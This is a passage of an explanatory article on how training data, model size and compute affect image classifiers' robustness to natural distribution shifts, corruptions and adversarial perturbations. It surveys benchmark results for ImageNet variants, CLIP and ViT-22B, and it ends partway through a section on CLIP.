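# How scale affects natural-shift robustness, human-like errors and adversarial robustness

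## Scale, changed inputs and attacked inputs

Robustness is how well a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from its training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. A picture may differ from the training pictures without anyone intending to cause errors, for example because it was taken with a new camera or in bad weather, or because it is a drawing. It may also differ because someone altered it to make the classifier fail. Since the early 2010s, developers have made these models and their training sets many times larger. Researchers have tried to measure how this growth affects both kinds of failure, and have checked whether larger models make mistakes on the same pictures as people do.

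### Image classifiers and ImageNet

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The function has adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on example pictures, adjusting the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. They then test it on pictures they did not use in training, usually by measuring top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

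The reference collection for this task is ImageNet. Its makers set out to cover most English nouns. They took the entries of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, ran image searches for each in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the right thing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 pictures in the full collection. The annual competition used a fixed subset of 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures. Researchers who write "ImageNet" without qualification usually mean this subset. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new pictures drawn in the same way as the reference training data. In practice, these are nearly always the pictures in the ImageNet validation set.

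A network called AlexNet, trained on this subset, beat all earlier methods in 2012, and for some years researchers usually trained models on about a million labelled pictures. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) traces how training sets grew after that. In 2017 researchers began using JFT, a private Google collection of 300 million labelled images. Labelling by hand is slow, so others turned to pictures that already come with text. The best-known result is CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million pairs of web images and captions. CLIP learns to match each picture to its own caption and not to other pictures' captions. A user can then classify a photograph by comparing it with written class names, without supplying any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. By 2025 some training runs used more than 40 billion image–text pairs. Siméoni and colleagues trained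 their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, without captions. They used self-supervision, where the training signal comes from the images themselves.

### What "scale" counts

Scale refers to three quantities that tend to rise together: the number of distinct training examples, the number of parameters, and training compute, which is the total arithmetic used in training. Training compute depends on how much arithmetic the model needs to process one picture, which is higher for a model with more parameters, and on how many pictures it processes in training, counting repeats. Researchers call this number of pictures "samples seen".

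Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, deliberately varied model size, dataset size and the number of samples seen in training. They trained CLIP-style models with image encoders of five sizes on web collections of 80 million, 400 million and about 2 billion image-text pairs, for 3, 13 or 34 billion samples, though they had the compute for only a few of the combinations with the two largest encoders. Samples include repeats, so training for 3 billion samples means nearly forty passes through the 80-million set but fewer than two through the 2-billion set. For a given model, both runs use the same compute, but the second has about 25 times as much data.

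Few published models come from such an orderly design. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 161 million images that its developers selected from 2 billion. The developers report that this dataset is an order of magnitude smaller than DINOv3's and that training used less than a third as many samples. Whether the model counts as large depends on whether one means parameters, data or samples. Comparing it with DINOv3 would also tell us little about the effect of any one of these, since all three differ between the models.

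Larger datasets also tend to be more varied. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings, whereas a collection of hundreds of millions of web images will include cartoons, sketches and product shots. A gain that seems to come from a dataset's size may therefore come from its content.

### Three ways to change a photograph

Suppose the ImageNet validation set contains a photograph of a lighthouse, taken at noon from across a bay, and a classifier labels it correctly.

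A tourist now photographs the same lighthouse at dusk from the foot of the tower, without editing the picture or consulting the classifier. This is a natural distribution shift, a change in the inputs that arises without anyone optimising against the model. A cartoon of the lighthouse would also be a natural shift.

A program can add artificial fog to the noon photograph. This is a synthetic corruption, a programmed distortion that does not depend on the model being tested. The same program could add fog to a million other pictures, and researchers could test any number of classifiers on the results.

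In the last case, someone with access to the classifier searches for a slight change to the noon photograph's pixel values that makes the classifier answer something other than "lighthouse". The changed picture can look identical to the original. A small input change found by search to make a particular model fail is called an adversarial perturbation. Another classifier might still get the changed picture right.

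Usage varies between papers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test pictures are unmodified and synthetic if someone has modified existing pictures to test robustness. Synthetic shifts therefore include both simulated fog and adversarial perturbations. When studying scale, it is better to separate the two, because only adversarial perturbations are chosen to fool the classifier.

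*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) points out that artificial shifts alter pictures the model has already classified, while natural shifts use pictures that are new to it. With fog or an attack, a researcher can therefore compare the model's answers on the same photograph before and after the change. With a natural shift, there is usually no earlier version of the picture, so the researcher can only compare average accuracy on two different sets of pictures, which may differ in difficulty for reasons nobody has identified.

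Whether an image is shifted also depends on the model's training data. A cartoon lighthouse is very different from the photographs in ImageNet, but a training set of billions of web images may include many like it.

### The standard test sets

Five test sets recur in this research. Each uses at least some ImageNet classes, so that researchers can score an ImageNet classifier on it without retraining.

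ImageNet-V2 is the mildest change. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site and pictures uploaded in a similar period. ObjectNet differs more from ImageNet. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's, and deliberately has no training set.

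ImageNet-R (for "renditions") contains 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, embroideries, toys and tattoos. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) found many of the images through searches such as "lighthouse cartoon" and then checked them by hand.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs, although the paper that introduced it is titled *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The team downloaded pictures for 200 classes and removed every one that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly. For dragonflies, this left 8,925 of 81,413 pictures, which the team thinned out so that no single type of mistake dominated, then picked 80 by hand. Because the team filtered against ResNet-50 rather than the models researchers test later, ImageNet-A is a natural shift for most models,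 though one selected for difficulty.

The corruptions come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used programs to apply 15 distortions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity.

Raw accuracy on any of these sets depends on both how good a classifier is in general and how well it withstands the change. Researchers therefore often also report effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts.

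### How large is a small change?

An attacker who may change a picture without limit can simply replace the lighthouse with a cat, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Let $x$ be the original list of pixel values and $\delta$ the list of changes, so that the attacked picture is $x+\delta$. A norm condenses $\delta$ into a single number that stands for its size. Two norms dominate:

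$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one entry. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. Under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, an attacker can change all 150,528 entries at once, each by up to 4 of the 255 levels. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 116 and 124. Taori and colleagues used budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255. One network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R had been adversarially trained (trained on inputs perturbed to raise its own loss) at 4/255.

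The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so an L2 budget limits the total change rather than each entry separately. With a budget of 0.5 on the rescaled values, an attacker could move one channel of one pixel by half its range and change nothing else, or spread the budget evenly and move every entry by about a third of one level. Figures for the two norms are not interchangeable, since a perturbation that moves every entry by the full 4/255 has an L2 norm of about 6.1, twelve times the 0.5 budget.

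In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) define the adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to a picture, in L2 norm, that changes the classifier's answer. Its length is therefore the distance from the picture to the nearest point where the answer changes. For random noise, they pick a random direction and measure how far along it the answer changes. For a given picture and classifier, the two definitions differ only in how the direction is chosen.

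Neither norm is a good measure of what people notice. Shifting the lighthouse photograph sideways by a few pixels produces a large $\delta$ under both norms, but nobody would call the picture different. Researchers use these norms because they are exact and easy to compute with. A result at 4/255 strictly applies only to that budget.

### Average-case and worst-case risk

Write $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the correct label and $D$ for the distribution that the pictures come from. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ordinary risk is the expected loss on a fresh picture, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, and a researcher estimates it as the error rate on a test set. For a natural shift the formula stays the same and a new distribution, of dusk photographs or cartoons, takes the place of $D$. For corruptions there is one more source of chance, the change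 $c$, drawn from a distribution $C$ of possible changes:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\ell(f(c(x)),y)\big]$$

This is the average-case risk. The worst-case risk replaces the draw from $C$ with a maximum over everything the budget permits:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case risk, or the accuracy that remains after an attacker alters each picture within the budget. The worst-case risk still averages over pictures, but it uses the worst allowed change to each picture instead of averaging over changes.

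A classifier can be accurate on randomly changed inputs and still fail on every attacked input. Suppose the budget allows exactly 1,000 possible changes to each photograph, and the classifier answers correctly under all but one of them, which differs from photograph to photograph. If the change is chosen at random, the classifier scores 99.9%. If an attacker chooses it, the classifier scores 0%, because the attacker can always choose the change that causes an error.

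In the formula for robust accuracy, the maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead put the minimum outside the probability, defining adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any $\delta$ within the budget produces. Read literally, this means the attacker applies the same change to every photograph. If the toy classifier's bad changes are spread evenly, that attacker causes an error on one photograph in a thousand, and accuracy stays at 99.9%.

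Now suppose the budget permits a million changes to each photograph. A classifier that fails on 1,000 of them for every photograph has an average accuracy of 99.9% and a robust accuracy of zero. If its developers improve it until it fails on only one change per photograph, its average accuracy rises to 99.9999%, but its robust accuracy is still zero. A cruder classifier that fails on a fifth of the changes for half the photographs, and on none for the other half, has an average accuracy of only 90% but a robust accuracy of 50%. So models can rank differently on average-case and worst-case performance.

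If every change in $C$ fits inside the budget, the average-case risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk, since a mean is never larger than a maximum. A model that withstands all attacks at 4/255 therefore also withstands random noise within that limit. But heavy fog and cartoon renditions change many pixel values by much more than four levels, so even a perfect score against attacks at 4/255 would not guarantee robustness on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R.

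At a real budget of 4/255, with whole-number levels, each entry can take up to nine values, and the number of possible pictures around a single photograph can run to more than 143,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, and random trials would miss bad changes that make up a tiny fraction of them. Bad changes can be this rare when a random direction seldom points towards the nearest place where the model's answer flips. An attack algorithm instead searches for a bad change, typically by following the model's gradients. If it misses one, the model appears more robust than it is.

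If more data, parameters and compute lower the average-case risk, the definitions don't determine whether the worst-case risk also falls. Training on a thousand times as many pictures might make bad changes rarer around every photograph without eliminating them around any, as in the improved toy classifier, or it might eliminate them around some photographs. Both outcomes could give the same results on a test set of randomly changed pictures.

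## Surveys of many models on natural distribution shift

A classifier may do well on ObjectNet because it copes with odd viewpoints or because it is good at classifying images in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under shift, compared with 5 for the first. Ranking the models by accuracy under shift doesn't reflect this difference. Ranking them by the size of the drop is also unsatisfactory, because it requires knowing what drop to expect from an ordinary model at 80% or 90%.

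### Effective robustness

The remedy is to measure what ordinary models do. Taori and colleagues took 78 "standard" models, which their developers had trained only on the ImageNet competition set and without any special measures for robustness. They plotted each model as a point, with its ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy under shift on the vertical axis, and fitted a line through the points. For any ImageNet accuracy $x$, the line gives a baseline $\beta(x)$, the accuracy under shift that one would expect of an ordinary model. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ are a model's accuracies on the standard and shifted sets, its effective robustness is

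$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero, however accurate it is. A positive $\rho$ means that the model lies above the line.

The axes of these plots show the logit of accuracy, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies can hold over only part of the range, whereas the logit has no upper or lower limit. Equal steps in accuracy are also unequal amounts of progress. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. On the logit scale, the first step has a length of 0.04 and the second 0.70. Another reason for using the logit is that it gave the best straight-line fits. The line becomes a curve when converted back into percentages.

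The most accurate model in the survey is EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a convolutional network that Google trained on ImageNet and 300 million JFT pictures. It scores 88.3% on ImageNet. The baseline curve predicts that a model this accurate will score 79.7% on ImageNet-V2, a drop of 8.6 points. It actually scores 80.8%, a drop of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. This gain removes only about one in twenty of the errors that the baseline predicts, and most of the drop remains. The drop seems to be a failing of the models, since people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

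Effective robustness alone can mislead, because a training method might raise $\rho$ by lowering a model's ImageNet accuracy a lot and its accuracy under shift somewhat less. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that the method produces in a given model. A useful method has to improve both measures.

### The survey of 204 ImageNet models

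Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions, about a billion predictions in all. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than the competition set.

When accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the standard models lie almost exactly on a line, with an r² of 1.00 (r² is the share of the variation among models that the line accounts for). The r² is 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two collections of single video frames. The collection with the lower r² has categories that match ImageNet's poorly. A standard model's ImageNet accuracy therefore predicts its ImageNet-V2 accuracy closely, and knowing its architecture adds hardly anything to the prediction.

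Most attempts to make models more robust left them on this line. Developers had altered training images with noise, blur, cut-outs or mixtures of two photographs, changed the network's internal filters, or used adversarial training. Many of these methods helped with synthetic changes but helped little or not at all with the natural dataset shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

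Adversarial training did help with one kind of natural change. The researchers took short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to a person and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models beat the baseline by an average of 6.7 points on one collection of these runs and 4.9 points on the other. But adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy so much that, among ResNet-50 networks, average accuracy on the worst frames was 8.5 points lower than without it on the first collection and 0.7 points lower on the second.

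Training on more data was the only method that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains were uneven. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million JFT pictures scored −0.23, slightly below the baseline, despite having about 300 times as much data as a standard model. The amount of data therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

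To test whether the amount of training data alone affects robustness, Taori and colleagues trained models on random samples containing a half, a quarter and so on down to one thirty-second of the ImageNet competition set, and on subsets with 500, 250 and 125 classes. Accuracy fell each time, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not change. They tested only datasets smaller than ImageNet and note that a benefit might begin only at larger sizes.

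ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R behave differently from the milder sets. ImageNet-A includes only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so less accurate models score close to 0.5%, the chance level for 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. A very large gain on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect only an ordinary gain on ImageNet.

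On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, the best models trained on extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, more than ten times the gains on ImageNet-V2. Some methods that use no extra data also did well. An adversarially trained network with built-in denoising reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its counterpart without the intervention. Taori and colleagues warn that the Instagram training pictures may include renditions, which ImageNet leaves out, and that they did not know how many.

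### Where the line holds and where it breaks

These results all concerned ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general the pattern was, using more than 3,000 trained models. They replaced the logit with the probit (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution), which has nearly the same shape. Their models included methods much older than deep learning, such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression.

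For many shifts, the models fell close to a line relating accuracy under shift to ordinary accuracy. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, R² was above 0.99 on four other test sets with compatible classes. It was 0.98 for models tested on satellite photographs taken years after their training pictures, with accuracy scored on the worst-performing region of the world. The team also varied model size, regularisation, training length and training set size, down to 1% of the original set. In each case, the models moved along the same line. So more parameters, more training and more data *of the same kind* raised accuracy under shift only as much as the line predicted from the gain in ordinary accuracy.

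The linear trend failed on other shifts. In one dataset, models must find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training images, and the shift comes from differences in staining and imaging procedures. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, so that it varied most in the directions in which the pictures vary most, R² rose to 0.93.

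They offer a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear at all. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and pictures of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. Under the shift, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + s\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction chosen at random and $s$ is the size of the push, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier outputs the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ can be taken to have length one. Working out its accuracy on each distribution, and writing $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit, gives

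$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{s}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier, and the second is a classifier's deviation from that line. When the dimension $d$ is high, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the team's simulation, which uses 100,000 dimensions, this is about 0.003, and the classifiers fall on the line.

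The result depends on $\Delta$ being independent of the classifier. Someone who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta=-\theta$, which makes the second term about 300 times larger than for a random direction and stops it from shrinking as $d$ grows. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can then perform very differently under the shift. The comparison with adversarial attacks is loose, since this shift moves each class as a whole while an attacker alters images one at a time. But it does suggest that the regularity found in the surveys is specific to shifts that nobody chose with the models in mind. Pretraining data that contain information about $\Delta$ could also break the independence, and the model can then end up above the line.

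Results for pretrained models were mixed. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) ImageNet-pretrained models on each task's own data. On a CIFAR-10 reproduction and the satellite pictures, the models became more accurate but stayed on the same line as models without pretraining. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new locations, they fell on a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with unfamiliar camera positions but are of little use for satellite pictures, which are all taken from directly above.

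### Data, model size and training time

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied model size, dataset size and training length separately. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, on subsets of a larger ImageNet collection. The subsets contained 1 million to 13 million pictures, and training lasted 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. They then fine-tuned every model on the ImageNet competition set and measured its errors on several shifted sets.

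Going from the least data and shortest training to the most data and longest training cut the wide network's errors under shift by 20 to 30%. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the wide network, with the same data and training length, cut errors by up to 20%, and generally by more when there were more data. The effects of network size, data and training length depended on one another. With fewer than the full 13 million pictures, training the wide network for 1.12 million steps gave worse accuracy than stopping at 457,000, probably because of overfitting.

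These are reductions in error, not measurements of effective robustness, so a model that only moved up the line would show them too. A survey of 39 models in the same paper points in this direction. Djolonga and colleagues tested how well they could distinguish twelve families of models by ImageNet accuracy alone, and how much adding a robustness score helped. Most scores added little.

To find out what the larger models had learned, they made 611,608 pictures by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto uncluttered natural backgrounds at varying positions, sizes and rotations. More pretraining data made accuracy more even across positions and angles, and the effect was stronger in the larger network. Among object sizes, accuracy improved most for small objects that filled 10 to 20% of the picture.

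They also found that just testing a network at a different image resolution could considerably raise its accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. A difference of a few points between two published scores on these datasets may therefore come from how the researchers cropped and resized the images.

### CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021 and tested zero-shot, departed from the pattern much more clearly. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) lists its scores beside those of Google's models. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50 (76.1%). It also scored 70.1% on ImageNet-V2, 88.9% on ImageNet-R, 72.3% on ObjectNet and 77.2% on ImageNet-A.

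The comparison with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A is unfair to ResNet-50, because the dataset's makers removed every image their ResNet-50 classified correctly. ObjectNet gives a fairer comparison. L/16, a Google network trained on JFT images and then given a final layer trained on ImageNet, scored 86.7% on ImageNet and 63.8% on ObjectNet. CLIP scored 10 points lower on ImageNet but more than 8 points higher on ObjectNet.

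*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models*, by Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, examines what robust models have in common. It counts a model as robust if it has at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Of more than two hundred models, only three met this standard on natural shifts: the largest CLIP tested and two Google models, ALIGN and BASIC. All three had a large image network, learned from images paired with text, used at least 400 million training examples, and trained long enough to become accurate. NoisyStudent reached 88.3% on ImageNet but kept only 81% of that accuracy under shift. A smaller CLIP trained on the same 400 million pairs as the largest one kept 77% of its accuracy, so the data alone did not make a model robust.

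No model passed on artificial shifts, such as noise, blur and restyled pictures. The largest CLIP kept 68% of its accuracy on these shifts, compared with 94% on natural shifts.

The list of shared properties deserves limited weight because it rests on only three successes, and the properties occur together, so one cannot tell which of them caused the successes. The 90% rule also does not measure effective robustness, since a model can keep a larger share of its accuracy merely by moving up the ordinary trend line.

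### ViT-22B

Google's ViT-22B shows the effect of scaling up one kind of model, the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small square patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. ViT-22B has 21.7 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest earlier vision transformer. Djolonga and colleagues trained it on about 4 billion JFT pictures, going through the set roughly three times. They compared it with five smaller vision transformers, none of them trained on ImageNet, using a fixed table to match JFT's labels to ImageNet's. The models appear below from smallest to largest, with accuracies in per cent.

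| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 70.7 | 62.9 | 52.9 | 81.4 | 51.1 |
| L/16 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 64.6 |
| g/14 | 76.3 | 70.5 | 62.6 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| G/14 | 76.6 | 70.9 | 63.3 | 90.2 | 75.1 |
| e/14 | 76.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 90.6 | 75.3 |
| ViT-22B | 78.5 | 72.5 | 66.9 | 91.6 | 79.9 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by 7.8 points on ImageNet, 14.0 on ObjectNet and 28.8 on ImageNet-A. Scale seems to help far more with shifted pictures than with ordinary ones. Djolonga and colleagues wrote in 2020 that scale "disproportionately" improves performance under shift, but in the ViT-22B paper they call the gains "in line with the improvements on ImageNet".

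The two descriptions are compatible because percentage points and logits measure progress differently. A line drawn through the two smallest models, with ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy on logit axes, predicts 66.7% on ObjectNet at ViT-22B's ImageNet accuracy of 78.5%. ViT-22B scored 66.9%, and the three models of intermediate size also lie within about a point of the line. The same method predicts 81.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the 79.9% that ViT-22B reached. By this rough test, ViT-22B followed its family's trend and did not exceed it. It still kept 85% of its ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, up from 75% for B/16, so a model can pass a fixed cut-off such as 90% just by following the trend.

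The whole family may nevertheless lie above the line for models trained only on ImageNet. ViT-22B loses 6.0 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while the baseline of Taori and colleagues loses 8.6 points even at 88% accuracy, where the gap is narrower than at lower accuracies. If so, the training data are a more likely cause than the size of any one model, but showing this would take experiments that vary only the data. Comparing the models in this series can't isolate that effect, because some of the smaller ones were trained on different portions of JFT and for different numbers of steps.

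### What fine-tuning does

The models in the table had never trained on ImageNet. When Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-22B on it with larger images (560 by 560 pixels), ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.5% to 90.6% and ObjectNet accuracy from 66.9% to 75.7%. Errors fell by 56% on ImageNet but by only 27% on ObjectNet. On a plot of ObjectNet accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, fine-tuned models move up and a long way to the right, so their effective robustness falls. A fine-tuned B/16 scored 87.0% on ImageNet and 57.8% on ObjectNet. Without fine-tuning, ViT-22B was more than 8 points worse than this small model on ImageNet but 9 points better on ObjectNet.

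Some of the ImageNet gain probably comes from learning how ImageNet's annotators assigned labels, which helps much less on other datasets. A comparison in the same paper fits this explanation. The team froze ViT-22B's image network and tested two classifiers on top of it. A single layer trained on ImageNet labels reached 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet. A text network trained to match the frozen image features, much as in CLIP, reached only 85.9% on ImageNet but 87.6% on ObjectNet. The text-based classifier used somewhat larger images, which could account for part of the 13-point difference on ObjectNet.

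Miller and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where models pretrained on ImageNet and tested without further training deviated from the usual line, with closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. Fine-tuned models lay on the line. Miller and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which accuracy rose and effective robustness fell during fine-tuning.

The loss is partly avoidable. According to *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025), Wortsman and colleagues found a good compromise in 2022 by taking a weighted average of CLIP's original and fine-tuned parameters. The resulting single model does well both on ordinary pictures and under distribution shift.

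### Which test sets still leave room

By early 2023, the best scores on ImageNet-R were close to the maximum. Three models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% among the zero-shot results that Djolonga and colleagues list, and replacing a 3.9-billion-parameter image network with ViT-22B made no difference. The best scores on ImageNet-A were about 90%. Scores on ObjectNet were lower and still rose with model size, from 84.9% for the 3.9-billion-parameter network to 87.6% for ViT-22B.

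ImageNet-V2 is harder to judge. The best fine-tuned model reached 84.7%, about 6 points below its score on ImageNet, where accuracy had almost stopped rising with model size. These figures are all more than three years old, and newer vision and multimodal models may well score higher.

Researchers still rely on these sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP* (2026), a study of methods that adjust CLIP during testing, uses ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of ImageNet's classes) as its natural shifts. According to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey on AI governance, *LAION-C* (2025) argues that ImageNet-C is often no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data, and introduces a harder set of corruptions in response. *LAION-C* itself calls the extent of such models' generalisation "underexplored". The argument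 concerns synthetic corruptions, but it applies at least as well to the cartoons and toys of ImageNet-R, since web collections are full of both.

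## Experiments that separate data, model size and test-set overlap

Several groups have trained new models that differ in one respect at a time, because surveys of published models can't show which of the many differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier put CLIP so far above the trend line.

### Captions, prompts and loss

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the use of captions during training, the use of written prompts such as "a photo of a lighthouse" during testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to place matching items close together and mismatched items far apart.

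To isolate the effect of captions, the team needed pictures that had both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that users had attached to 463,622 of the competition's training pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 on these pictures and their text with CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with class labels. The first scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the second 48.7%. On most shifted test sets, however, both kinds of model fell on the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

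This experiment used only half a million training pictures and both networks were weak, so it doesn't show directly what captions do at CLIP's level of accuracy. The team's second experiment used YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. CLIP's method does produce effective robustness on this dataset, and the team removed nearly all the language from the training. They started with a network trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. To get class labels, they searched the text for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class. After fine-tuning on these, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the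 two had similar effective robustness.

Captions therefore seem to matter indirectly, because they make varied web pictures usable for training and this variety moves a model off the ImageNet line.

Changing the prompts did little by itself. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, including some padded with random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect. If a model guesses on half the pictures, its accuracy roughly halves on both test sets, but the baseline curve predicts a steeper fall under shift, so the model ends up above the curve. The loss also did little by itself, as networks trained on ImageNet pictures with SimCLR and similar methods showed little or no effective robustness.

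Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution determines robustness. This is well supported as a claim about which images a model sees, but less secure as a claim that the number of images makes no difference at any scale. They relied on subset experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues for the effect of dataset size, and those experiments used no more images than ImageNet contains.

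### Labels and architecture

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) asked a similar question about CLIP using different test images. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, most of them synthetic distortions such as noise, low contrast and rotation. CLIP's average accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 55.9% for a standard ResNet-50. They then examined three possible reasons for CLIP's strong results.

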